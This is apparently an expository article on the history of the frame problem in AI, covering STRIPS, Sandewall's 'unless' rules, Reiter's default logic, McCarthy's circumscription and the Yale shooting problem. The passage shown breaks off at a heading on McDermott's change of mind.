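McCarthy conceded that this would fail if it were completely random which actions affected which fluents, but in that case people could not easily tell what had changed either. His reply shows that short proofs can exist in an orderly domain, but not how a program would find them, which he set aside as part of the heuristic problem. He also admitted that his full proposal required more than anyone had yet put into a set of axioms for AI.

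### Where the name comes from

McCarthy later acknowledged that the 1969 paper did not explain the word "frame" very well. In his notes for *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), he traced it to a "frame of reference", like the co-ordinate systems used in physics. A point in space has three co-ordinates, and one can change while the other two stay the same. McCarthy and Hayes had supposed that independent aspects of the world might be attached to a frame in a similar way, so that an action would change some co-ordinates and leave the rest unchanged.

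By 1987 some researchers were calling the frame problem the persistence problem, which McCarthy thought was perhaps a better name. It describes the difficulty more directly, since "frame" refers to one proposed solution. Raphael had used "frame" for the complete description of a situation, so the word had no settled meaning even among the people working on the problem.

Minsky then used the word "frame" in a different sense. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, a frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A person or program selects a frame from memory and adjusts its details to fit the current situation. People then confused the two senses often enough that a University of Texas course page, *The Frame Problem*, includes a note that the problem has nothing to do with Minsky's frames.

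### Three sketches of a way out

McCarthy and Hayes sketched three possible solutions and developed none of them fully. One was the frame itself. The programmer attaches a number of fluents to a frame and describes each action by listing the fluents it changes, and all the others are presumed unchanged. Assignment in a programming language already works like this. After x := 5, the variable y has the value it had before, and no programmer needs to write that down. For a person p who goes from x to y, McCarthy and Hayes wrote:

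location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

The value of tryfor(y, x) is y if p can get to y, and x if something bars the way.

McCarthy worked out the logic more fully in 1987. Let a(f, v, s) be the situation that results from giving fluent f the value v in situation s. General axioms then guarantee that f has the value v in the new situation and that every other fluent has its old value. Painting a block now takes a single sentence and no frame axioms of its own:

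result(paint(x, c), s) = a(color(x), c, s)

The program still has to prove that color(x) and loc(y) are different fluents. This seems to require an axiom for every pair, although numbering the kinds of fluent would reduce this to one axiom per kind. More seriously, anyone who tells the program about a new fluent must know which frame to attach it to. McCarthy objected that this defeats the purpose of letting a program learn facts independently of one another. The method also gives wrong answers when one fluent depends on another, as when moving one block changes which blocks are above which. This is a case of what researchers later called *ramification*. STRIPS, the planner that Raphael's group designed to replace QA3, relied on a similar presumption that unmentioned facts stay the same.

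Another sketch added three operators to the logic: normally(Φ), consistent(Φ) and probably(Φ). A program may add consistent(Φ) if the sentence Φ does not contradict the sentences it already has. From normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ) it may infer probably(Φ). McCarthy and Hayes designed these operators mainly for the *qualification problem*, the impossibility of listing everything that might prevent an action from succeeding, but they thought that many frame problems might yield to the same treatment. For the telephone call, one could write:

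at(Bill, Home, S0) → normally(at(Bill, Home, S1))

A program with no information to the contrary could then infer that Bill is probably still at home in S1. Unlike entailment, this kind of inference is not monotonic, because adding the information that Bill had gone out would block it.

The rule for consistent(Φ) is not computable, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested settling for a weaker test that uses a particular proof procedure. The operator "probably" is very crude. If every premise of an argument is probable, the rules make the conclusion probable too, so Bill would probably still be at home after a thousand actions. McCarthy and Hayes expected that a program would sometimes derive both probably(Φ) and probably(¬Φ), and thought that this should prompt it to search for a contradiction. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

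The third proposal is easy to miss because it comes in a review of philosophical work at the end of the paper. The program treats everything true before an action as still true afterwards, then adds the action's effects, which often produces a contradiction. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different) included a method for making an inconsistent set of beliefs consistent. McCarthy and Hayes suggested using this method to decide which old facts to give up. The discarded facts would be the ones the action had changed, so nobody would have to list them in advance.

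They had not investigated this in detail. Suppose a robot pushes a box from B to C. The program then has the old fact that the box is at B, the new fact that it is at C, and a general law that nothing is in two places at once. Giving up any one of the three restores consistency, and logic alone provides no reason to choose the first, so even in this simple case the method would have to supply one.

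## The first repairs: frame rules, STRIPS and "unless"

A program can also carry facts from one situation to the next by a rule of inference. Hayes called such rules *frame rules* in his 1973 paper. A frame rule permits the step

from "φ holds in s" to "φ holds in result(a, s)"

whenever the sentence φ, the action a and the program's other information meet a stated condition. A frame axiom covers one kind of action and one kind of fluent, but a frame rule covers every pair that meets its condition. The condition can also concern the sentences themselves, such as which predicates they contain or whether the program can prove something. Without a condition, the rule would carry a brick's old position through the very action that moves it, and the program would contradict itself.

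### Toy bricks

Hayes compared four frame rules using the example of toy bricks on a table. Suppose brick A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. Someone lifts B onto D, with A still on top of B. A child watching this knows without being told that C stays where it is.

To use the frame that McCarthy and Hayes sketched in 1969, the programmer sorts predicates and actions into groups called *blocks*. The resulting rule is that a fact survives any action in a different block. If colour and painting are in one block, and "on", "above" and moving are in another, then brick A keeps its colour when brick B moves. But the rule cannot establish that brick C is still on the table, because "on" and moving share a block, so the program still needs frame axioms for the bricks that stay put.

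Under Hayes's own proposal, *causal connection*, a change to object y cannot affect object x if x is not connected to y. Each brick can be treated as connected to itself and to every brick beneath it. C does not rest on B, so C stays on the table when B moves, and the same would hold for a thousand other bricks that do not rest on B. A does rest on B, so the rule carries over no facts about A. This is correct for "A is above C", which becomes false, but the rule also fails to carry over "A is on B" and "A is red", which remain true. The programmer also has to connect D to the move, or the rule would preserve "D has nothing on it", which is no longer true.

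*Micro-Planner Reference Manual* (Sussman and Winograd, 1970) describes MICRO-PLANNER, a programming language based on Carl Hewitt's PLANNER. The language uses a single database for the current state of the world, with no situation arguments. To put X on Y, a program finds what X is on, erases that fact and asserts that X is on Y. Moving B from C to D therefore erases on(B, C) and adds on(B, D), while everything else stays in the database. Sussman and Winograd contrasted this with the chain of deductions that a theorem prover would need.

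Hayes expressed the method as a frame rule under which a simple fact carries over unless the program can derive that the action erases it. The programmer has to provide for every erasure. If the database also contains above(A, C), something must remove it when B moves. Sussman and Winograd offered two ways to handle this. The programmer could write "erasing theorems", which run whenever the program erases a fact and deal with the consequences, or could leave "above" out of the database and have the program work it out from "on" each time. A forgotten erasure could easily go unnoticed. As Hayes pointed out, the language has no true negation, so a false fact left in the database never produces a contradiction.

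### STRIPS

Hayes's remaining example was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished. They shared Raphael's objection to Green's method and decided to name only the relations an action affects and assume that all the others remain valid.

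STRIPS represents a state as a list of sentences. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the published paper, defined each action by an *operator* with three parts. The *precondition* must follow from the current list before the planner can use the operator. The *delete list* contains sentences that may no longer be true afterwards, and the *add list* contains the new ones. Their operator for pushing object k from place m to place n is:

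```
push(k, m, n)
    precondition:  atrobot(m) and at(k, m)
    delete list:   atrobot(m), at(k, m)
    add list:      atrobot(n), at(k, n)
```

Suppose the robot is at c with Box2, while Box1 is at b and Box3 is at d. Both parts of the precondition of push(Box2, c, b) are on the list, so the planner can apply the operator:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| atrobot(c) | atrobot(b) |
| at(Box2, c) | at(Box2, b) |
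| at(Box1, b) | at(Box1, b) |
| at(Box3, d) | at(Box3, d) |

The new state is the old one, minus the delete list, plus the add list. The sentence at(Box1, b) remains in the new state because the program never removed it. Nobody has to state, and the planner doesn't prove, that pushing Box2 leaves Box1 alone. Nilsson and Fikes described this updating as an "extra-logical mechanism", since it takes place outside the system of deduction. For the earlier example of 20 actions and 50 fluents, the operators need 40 entries for the changes and none of the 960 frame axioms. A new fluent that no action affects requires no new entries.

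STRIPS kept a version of Green's theorem prover but used it only for questions about a single state. To gather three boxes in one place, it first tries to prove that they are already together. When the proof fails, the unfinished part shows what is missing. The planner then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, such as pushing Box2 to b, and makes that operator's precondition its next goal. With the robot starting at a, STRIPS found the plan goto(a, c), push(Box2, c, b), goto(b, d), push(Box3, d, b). Fikes and Nilsson reported that Green's program had solved only a simpler, two-step version.

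STRIPS also avoids copying every fact into every state, a problem that had worried Raphael. It stores the initial sentences once and keeps two short lists for each later state, one of deletions from the initial state and one of additions to it. Before it calls the theorem prover, it hides the deleted sentences. Theorem proving was still slow, and took about 50 of the 66 seconds spent on a more realistic version of the box problem.

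Things in a real room may change in ways that no operator describes. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled that the state after Shakey acted often differed from the one the planner expected. They therefore added a program that worked backwards from the goal to find which facts the rest of the plan depended on. After each step, it checked only those facts, since most of the differences did not matter to the plan.

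### Incomplete knowledge and derived facts

As Lespérance notes in *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem*, the STRIPS approach works only when the program has complete information about the state. Suppose a program's only information is that brick A is on B or on C, with nothing on top of A. Moving A onto D would succeed in either case. But one operator for this move requires on(A, B) and the other requires on(A, C), and the program can prove neither, so it finds no plan. In the simpler form of STRIPS that Lespérance teaches, a state is just the set of fluents that are true, and such a set cannot express "on B or on C".

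Sentences containing "or" also make deletion harder. Nilsson and Fikes chose to delete every sentence in which a deleted fact appears, even if it is only one of several alternatives. They accepted that this would sometimes discard sentences unnecessarily, because they wanted the new list to be consistent whenever the old one was.

Derived facts cause trouble even when the program has complete information. When B moves from C to D, the operator deletes on(B, C) and adds on(B, D). If the program has earlier derived above(A, C) and stored it, the operator does not delete that sentence, so it stays stored although it is now false. The operator's delete list cannot include every such sentence in advance, because any number of bricks might be stacked on B.

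Fikes and Nilsson encountered this difficulty with adjacent boxes. They solved it by declaring some predicates primitive and storing every derived fact with the primitive facts it depends on. If "on" is primitive, the program stores above(A, C) with on(A, B) and on(B, C), so above(A, C) becomes invalid when the program deletes on(B, C).

This works only if the program has the primitive facts. Someone might tell it that A is above C without telling it which bricks are in between. The program then has no "on" facts to attach to the sentence. If B moves, A may or may not still be above C, so the program may keep a false sentence or delete a true one.

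### Unless

Erik Sandewall proposed a way to express the STRIPS convention within logic at a workshop in 1971. He extended first-order logic with rules of the form

A, unless B ⇒ C

A program that has proved A may conclude C, provided that it cannot prove B. In the notation used here, his rule for the frame problem is:

is(o, p, s), unless ends(o, p, result(a, s)) ⇒ is(o, p, result(a, s))

If object o has property p in situation s, it still has p after action a, unless the program can prove that a ends this. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2008) called this the first proposal for a *default rule* for the frame problem. A default rule allows a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. The claim is fair if it means the first such rule that someone wrote out. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested in 1969 that their operator "normally"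 might serve this purpose, but had not worked out how. Sandewall had used "unless" since 1967, in a program called Lisp A, to set aside unlikely exceptions such as the ceiling falling down.

The rule has an advantage over a delete list because the program can deduce what an action ends. One of Sandewall's examples was that if x supports y and x moves to a place, y moves there too. For the bricks, one could add that if B stops being above C, so does everything resting on B. The program can then prove that A stops being above C, however many bricks lie between A and B. Sandewall regarded such chains of deduction as his approach's main advantage over STRIPS. They were also an early treatment of indirect effects.

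But "unless" removed a distinction that McCarthy and Hayes had made. They marked a default conclusion as "probably" true, whereas under Sandewall's rule a program stores "C is on the table" in the same way whether it has proved this or merely assumed it. Rules can also block one another. Suppose A is true and the program has two rules:

- A, unless B ⇒ C
- A, unless C ⇒ B

If one rule concludes C unless B has been concluded, and another concludes B unless C has been concluded, then whichever rule a program applies first blocks the other. Sandewall noticed this in 1971 and suggested ranking the rules. Ray Reiter later drew on the proposal in his default logic.

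The condition "cannot prove B" is also a problem in practice, because a program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. If it stops too early, it may conclude that a brick that has been moved is still in its old place.

### Keeping as many old facts as possible

Hayes also considered the alternative, which he and McCarthy had taken from Rescher, of keeping as many of the old facts as are consistent with the new ones. A set of old facts is *maximal consistent* if it does not contradict the new facts and the general laws, but adding any other old fact would create a contradiction. With this method, no one has to write delete lists or rules about what an action ends.

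One of the two difficulties he saw is that consistency is undecidable in first-order logic, so no program can carry out the method in general. With a fixed, finite set of bricks, a program could try every arrangement, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly with the number of bricks.

The other is that there can be many maximal consistent sets. Before the move, the old facts are on(A, B), on(B, C), on(C, Table), on(D, Table) and above(A, C). The new fact is on(B, D). The laws are that each brick rests on exactly one thing, and that "above" follows from "on" in the usual way. The program has to give up on(B, C), since B cannot be on both C and D. But it cannot keep all the other old facts, because if A is on B, B is on D and D is on the table, then A is not above C. Giving up any one of three facts restores consistency:

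- If the program gives up above(A, C), the tower has simply moved to D.
- If it gives up on(A, B), A may have dropped onto C as B left.
- If it gives up on(D, Table), D may have ended up on top of C, with B and A on top of D.

Each choice leaves three old facts, so counting them does not decide between the choices. The programmer can get the right answer by ranking "on" above "above", or by leaving derived facts out of the comparison. Fikes and Nilsson made the same kind of decision when they declared some predicates primitive, and consistency alone does not determine it.

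### The missing theory of meaning

Hayes expected that hard problems would need both frame rules and methods based on consistency. He complained mainly that formal systems for the frame problem were multiplying without a clear theory of what they meant. Models provide such a theory for first-order logic, but nobody had given a comparable account of erasing a sentence or of "unless", so it was hard to tell whether an unexpected answer was a mistake. Sandewall recalls that Ivan Kramosil argued in 1975 that no such account was possible for nonmonotonic systems. Later work showed that Kramosil was wrong.

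Fikes and Nilsson eventually agreed with much of the criticism, and called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". They credited Vladimir Lifschitz with giving a satisfactory account in 1987. He proved that if the operators correctly describe what the actions do, every sentence on the final list for a plan the system accepts is true in the state the plan reaches. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a computer-checked proof of this theorem. But *How to Progress a Database II* (1995) argued that it was still unclear what adding and deleting sentences meant, especially when the program's information was incomplete.

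The STRIPS convention, that an operator leaves unchanged whatever it does not add or delete, is still in everyday use. PDDL, which *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes as a widely used planning language, has a STRIPS fragment. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) presents a method for learning operators from images, and those operators follow the same convention.

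## Default reasoning and circumscription

STRIPS and Sandewall's "unless" both rely on an *inertia default*, the rule that a fact persists through an action unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the telephone example, a program with this rule concludes that Bill is still at home after Ann looks up his number. If someone then adds the premise that Bill went out, the program should drop the conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that a proof from a set of premises is still a proof when more are added. McCarthy argued in *Circumscription* (1980) that extra axioms or ordinary rules of inference therefore could not help.

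*Nonmonotonic reasoning* is reasoning in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. In 1980, one issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published three formal theories of it: Ray Reiter's default logic, McCarthy's circumscription, and a logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. These theories supplied much of what Hayes had found missing in 1973, an account of what follows from a set of premises when some conclusions depend on a lack of information.

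### Default rules and extensions

Reiter noticed in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that AI programs often draw conclusions from the absence of information. Similarly, a traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in Air Canada's schedule concludes that there is none. The schedule lists only the flights that exist, since nobody could list every pair of cities without one. The traveller's conclusion is reasonable only if the schedule is complete.

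Reiter treated the frame problem in the same way, with a rule he paraphrased from Sandewall. The rule lets a program conclude that a cube is at some place after someone paints a box blue if the program tries and fails to prove that the cube is not there. As Reiter wrote it, the rule does not require the cube to have been there beforehand, so a program that knew nothing about the cube could conclude that it was anywhere. His later version adds that requirement.

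That version belongs to the general theory that Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, first issued as a technical report. A *default rule* has the form

A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C

where A is the *prerequisite*, B₁ to Bₙ are the *justifications* and C is the *consequent*. A program that believes A may conclude C, provided that each justification is consistent with what it believes. A *default theory* consists of a set D of such rules and a set W of ordinary first-order sentences, which are the facts the program is certain of.

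The proviso is circular, because what the program believes depends on which rules it has applied, and which rules it may apply depends on what it believes. Reiter's way out was to guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, set out the definition. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that meets three conditions:

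- It contains every sentence in W.
- It contains everything that its own sentences entail.
- For each rule A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C in D, if it contains A, and S does not entail the negation of any justification, then it contains C.

Here S is the guess, used only to test the justifications. An *extension* is a set E for which Γ(E) = E. This means that testing the justifications against E, and then deriving everything the facts and rules allow, gives exactly E.

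If an extension were defined as a smallest set of beliefs that includes the facts and obeys the rules, it could contain beliefs that nothing supports. Brewka and colleagues give an example with no facts and one rule, ": a / b", which allows the conclusion b if a is consistent. The set of all consequences of ¬a obeys the rule, because ¬a stops it from applying, and no smaller set inside it does. Reiter's test rejects this set because, when the set is used to check consistency, only logical truths can be derived, and ¬a is not one of them. The only extension consists of b and its consequences.

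### Nixon as Quaker and Republican

A default theory can have more than one extension. In a well-known example, which Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), also use, the facts are that Richard Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. The rules are that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

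republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

Suppose the guess is that Nixon is a pacifist. The first rule applies and yields this conclusion. The second does not apply, because its justification contradicts the guess. Applying the rules therefore gives back the guess, so it is an extension. By the same reasoning, the guess that he is not a pacifist is also an extension. A guess that leaves the question open is not, because both justifications are consistent with it, so both rules apply and produce a contradiction.

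A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, so it reaches no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, so either answer is acceptable. Sandewall's "unless" rules could block each other in the same way, and in default logic the two possible results are two extensions.

Some default theories have no extension. One example consists only of the rule ": ¬a / a", which allows the conclusion a if ¬a is consistent. If a candidate extension lacks a, the rule applies and adds a. If it contains a, the rule cannot apply, and nothing else supports a.

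### Alice, Bob and the frame default

Reiter's *frame default*, in the notation used here, is:

R(x, s) : R(x, result(a, s)) / R(x, result(a, s))

If x has property R in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that x still has it after action a, then a program may conclude that x does. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates it with a room that Alice is already in when Bob enters. Written with situations, the premises are:

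1. in(Alice, S0)
2. ¬in(Bob, S0)
3. ∀x ∀s in(x, result(enter(x), s))

Let S1 be result(enter(Bob), S0). Premise 3 entails that Bob is in the room in S1. In classical logic, the premises do not entail that Alice is there too, because in some models she leaves as Bob arrives. With the frame default, a program can conclude that she is still there, because she was in the room in S0 and nothing contradicts her being there in S1.

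Facts about where people are not also persist, and Lifschitz adds a matching rule for them:

¬in(x, s) : ¬in(x, result(a, s)) / ¬in(x, result(a, s))

If Carol was outside in S0, this rule keeps her outside in S1. It does not keep Bob outside, because premise 3 entails that he is inside, which contradicts the justification. The rule removes the need for separate premises stating that Bob's arrival leaves Alice and Carol where they were. If someone adds the premise ¬in(Alice, S1), the default no longer applies to Alice, so in(Alice, S1) is no longer a conclusion and no contradiction arises.

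Reiter did not test the frame default on any particular domain. Reasoning with default rules is also harder than reasoning in classical logic. Brewka and colleagues note that first-order default logic, unlike first-order logic, has no complete set of proof rules, so a sentence may follow from a default theory even though no general procedure would establish it.

Simple default theories are more manageable. In 1987 researchers discovered that the programming language Prolog, which treats any goal it fails to prove as false, already implemented part of default logic. Lifschitz turns the example of Alice and Bob into a Prolog program with three facts and three rules. The facts are that at first Alice is in the room and Bob is out of it, and that Bob then enters. Under the rules, anyone who enters is in afterwards, anyone who was in is still in unless Prolog can prove that they are out, and anyone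 who was out is still out unless Prolog can prove that they are in.

To find out whether Alice is in the room afterwards, Prolog checks that she was there before and then tries to prove that she is out. The attempt fails because she was not out before, so Prolog answers that she is in. Later programs called answer set solvers can list all the extensions of theories in this restricted form. By 2001 engineers had used a version of the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed.

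McDermott and Doyle's logic expresses consistency within its sentences, using an operator M. Mp means roughly that p is possible given everything else the program believes. McCarthy's example is a rule that if there may be a train on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them. The rule should not lead anyone to conclude that a train is there. If it did, a passenger hurrying to catch that train would think it had already arrived and give up, when he only needs to take the bridge. McCarthy admitted that circumscription might not handle this example entirely satisfactorily, since it does not deal with possibility directly.

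### Missionaries and cannibals

McCarthy first presented circumscription with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. The usual method records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings.

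McCarthy asked what justifies this way of representing the puzzle. He imagined someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one. If the questioner rules out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he is told the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Logically he is right, because each of these possibilities is true in some model of the puzzle's sentences, even after one adds ordinary knowledge about rivers and boats.

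McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a premise that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, since people do not need to be told this. He instead proposed a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts under consideration. For example, if the facts do not require a bridge, one conjectures that there is none.

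If used carelessly, the same rule would also imply that there are no oars, since the puzzle does not mention them either. McCarthy therefore restated the background knowledge so that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that as few things as possible prevent it. This requires the language to treat "something wrong with the boat" as an object it can refer to, which McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike.

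In a puzzle, the assumption is part of the rules. McCarthy accepted that someone who met these six people beside a real river should treat it only as a hypothesis. He did not think probabilities could replace it, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are. This plausibly describes how people think, but it doesn't show that probabilities would give worse answers once someone has raised those possibilities.

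### Minimal models

*Circumscription* turns this rule of conjecture into a formula. Let A(P) be a sentence containing the predicate P, and let A(p) be the same sentence with p in place of P. The circumscription of P in A(P) is:

A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p < P)

Here p < P means that everything with property p also has property P, but not the other way round. The formula therefore means that P satisfies the sentence A, and that no property true of only a proper subset of the things with property P also satisfies it. Because ∃p ranges over properties, the formula is second-order. McCarthy's 1980 version was a first-order template into which a program could substitute any suitable expression for p, and he adopted the second-order form in the mid-1980s.

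Circumscription can also be described in terms of models. One model of A(P) is smaller than another if they have the same objects and agree on everything except P, and the things that satisfy P in the first are only some of those that satisfy P in the second. A model is *minimal* in P if no model of A(P) is smaller. McCarthy proved that whatever follows from circumscribing P is true in every model that is minimal in P.

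Suppose there are two objects, B and C, and the only premise is isblock(B) ∨ isblock(C), that at least one of them is a block. There are four possibilities:

| Blocks | Is the premise true? | Is the model minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | not a model |
| B only | yes | yes |
| C only | yes | yes |
| B and C | yes | no |

The last model is not minimal because removing either block leaves the premise true. Circumscription therefore lets us conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which one it is. If we add the premise isblock(B) ∧ isblock(C), only the last model is left, and we can no longer conclude that there is exactly one block. Less desirably, circumscription also turns "B or C, or both" into "B or C, but not both".

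Circumscription is more general than default rules in one respect. Suppose the default is that one block is not on another unless stated otherwise. A program can apply this default to each block it can name and conclude that the block is not on B. McCarthy observed that the program still cannot conclude that there are no blocks on B, but that it can do so by circumscribing "on".

McCarthy insisted that circumscription "is not a 'non-monotonic logic'". It adds a sentence to the premises, and the rest is ordinary deduction. If the premises change, the program must work out a new sentence, which is how it loses old conclusions. He thought it better not to modify logic, because there are many temptations to do so and the modifications would be hard to keep compatible.

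Existing logic and its theory of models still apply to circumscription, which is an advantage, but the nonmonotonic part has only moved outside the deduction, where something has to decide which predicates to circumscribe and when to withdraw the result. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of a paper that appeared the following year, suggested keeping these decisions in a separate "policy" database, but admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory. The choice of vocabulary also matters, since the same facts about blocks can lead to different conjectures if the axioms use "above" instead of "on".

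### Minimising abnormality

In the 1985 draft, McCarthy used a single predicate, ab (for "abnormal"), to express many different defaults. For example, a bird can fly unless it is abnormal in the relevant respect. The respect is specified so that a penguin, which is abnormal with respect to flying, is still assumed to have feathers.

McCarthy treated some defaults as conventions about what people need to mention, rather than as claims about what is usually true. For example, a man who orders a bird cage can refuse to pay if the builder leaves off the top, even if he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, he should have said so. This convention would work even if most caged birds were penguins. The inertia default can also be a convention of this kind, in which someone describing an action mentions only what it changed.

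To apply the predicate to actions, one treats a fluent f as an object and writes holds(f, s) for "f is true in s". McCarthy's inertia axiom is then:

∀f ∀a ∀s ((holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s)) → holds(f, result(a, s)))

If a fluent f is true in situation s, and action a is not abnormal with respect to f in s, then f is still true after a. With this rule alone, a program would need to prove that looking up a number is not abnormal with respect to Bill's being at home, and so on for every other pair of action and fluent, which would bring back the frame axioms in a new form. McCarthy proposed circumscribing the abnormality predicate ab, so that an action is abnormal with respect to a fluent only when the other premises require it.

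If Alice disappears from the room as Bob enters, then her presence is true in S0 and false in S1, and the inertia axiom implies that ab holds of her presence and Bob's action. The premises do not require this or any other abnormality, because they contain no action that makes anyone leave. They therefore have a model in which ab is true of nothing, so a model with an unexplained disappearance is not minimal. In every minimal model, Alice is still in the room.

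The comparison works only if "holds" may vary while ab shrinks. To turn a model in which Alice vanishes into one in which she stays, one has to change where she is in S1 as well as remove the abnormality. If the facts about her whereabouts had to stay fixed, both models would be minimal and nothing would follow. The general formula therefore includes a list of other predicates Z that may change during the minimisation:

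A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z (A(p, z) ∧ p < P)

Here P is ab and Z is "holds". In the example with 20 actions and 50 fluents, the inertia axiom and a second one for facts that stay false should replace all 1,920 frame axioms. If an effect axiom makes a true fluent false, it and the inertia axiom together imply the abnormality, so nobody has to list the exceptions separately.

### When several models are minimal

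Unlike the premises about Alice, some premises require an abnormality without settling where it occurs, just as "B or C is a block" does not settle which object is the block. There are then several minimal models, and only what is true in all of them follows. Hanks and McDermott argued that this leaves a program with weak conclusions. They did not object to this in the Nixon example, since the facts do not settle whether he was a pacifist. But if one minimal model describes what would obviously happen and another describes something absurd, the program can conclude only that one or the other is the case.

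Reiter instead thought that a reasoner using his logic picks one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott found this appealing but impractical, because there is no general procedure for isolating a single extension and testing what belongs to it. Even with such a procedure, a program would need a reason to pick the sensible extension over the absurd one, and the default rules do not provide one.

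The inertia axiom therefore solves the frame problem only if the minimal models are the intended ones. McCarthy hoped this would be true of his axioms for moving and painting blocks, but it was not. Hanks and McDermott showed why with a much simpler example about a man and a gun.

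## The Yale shooting problem and the replies to it

In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man. Anyone who hears this story expects the man to die. Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale University, wrote it as four axioms in McCarthy's style and found that circumscribing abnormality does not yield the conclusion that he dies.

### Load, wait, shoot

In the notation used here, the axioms are:

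1. holds(Alive, S0)
2. ∀s holds(Loaded, result(load, s))
3. ∀s (holds(Loaded, s) → (ab(Alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(Dead, result(shoot, s))))
4. ∀f ∀a ∀s ((holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s)) → holds(f, result(a, s)))

Fred is alive at the start, and the gun is loaded after anyone loads it. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive. Axiom 4 is McCarthy's inertia axiom. No axiom mentions waiting, which is supposed to change nothing.

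Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after shooting. Without circumscription, the axioms entail that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but nothing about S2 or S3. We can see what circumscription adds by building a minimal model, starting at S0 and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it. Loading need not be abnormal, so Fred is alive in S1. Waiting need not be abnormal, so in S2 Fred is still alive and the gun still loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the shot abnormal, and Fred is dead in S3.

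One can also start at the end and assume first that the shot is not abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive. By axiom 3, the shot would be abnormal if the gun were loaded, so the gun is not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 waiting must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Nothing else needs to be abnormal, and Fred survives.

| | Built forwards | Built backwards |
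|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | ab(Alive, shoot, S2) | ab(Loaded, wait, S1) |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and every model has at least one of the two abnormalities. If the gun is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal, and if it is not, axiom 4 makes the waiting abnormal. (The axioms also make a hypothetical shot in S1 abnormal, but they do so in every model, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) Both models are therefore minimal. Circumscription yields only what is true in both, so a program can't determine whether Fred is alive or dead in S3.

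Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), noticed a smaller flaw. No axiom connects Dead with Alive, so Fred could be both, even in the first model. They also disliked the clause in axiom 3 that declares the shot abnormal, because it works like a STRIPS delete list. Their version drops that clause and states that shooting a loaded gun makes Fred not alive. The two models remain, along with a third in which Fred dies without a cause during the wait.

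### A default in conflict with itself

In the Nixon example, two conflicting rules produce the two extensions. The shooting example has only one default, that things are normal, but Hanks and McDermott found that its applications conflict, because assuming the waiting was normal forces the shot to be abnormal, and vice versa.

They got the same result in default logic, with this rule in place of circumscription:

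: ¬ab(f, a, s) / ¬ab(f, a, s)

There are again two extensions, one for each model. McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic also gave two answers, and all three logics still did when Hanks and McDermott replaced the situation calculus with another representation of time. They concluded that these logics were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of default reasoning.

In *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) described a similar case that Lifschitz had found. Someone tries to put block A on block B and then tries to put B on C. Each attempt succeeds unless something is wrong, but nobody can move B while A is on top of it, so the second attempt fails if the first succeeds. There are two minimal models, the expected one and one in which the first attempt fails for no apparent reason and the second succeeds.

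McCarthy traced this to the meaning of "if" in classical logic. "If the first attempt succeeds, the second fails" is equivalent to "at least one of the attempts fails", which treats the two alike. Every model in which the first succeeds therefore has a counterpart in which the second does. The person who wrote the axiom knew which attempt interferes with which, but the implication doesn't express this. The backwards construction of Fred's survival depends on the same loss of information, because it uses axiom 3 in reverse to infer from a harmless shot that the gun was empty.

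### McDermott's change of mind

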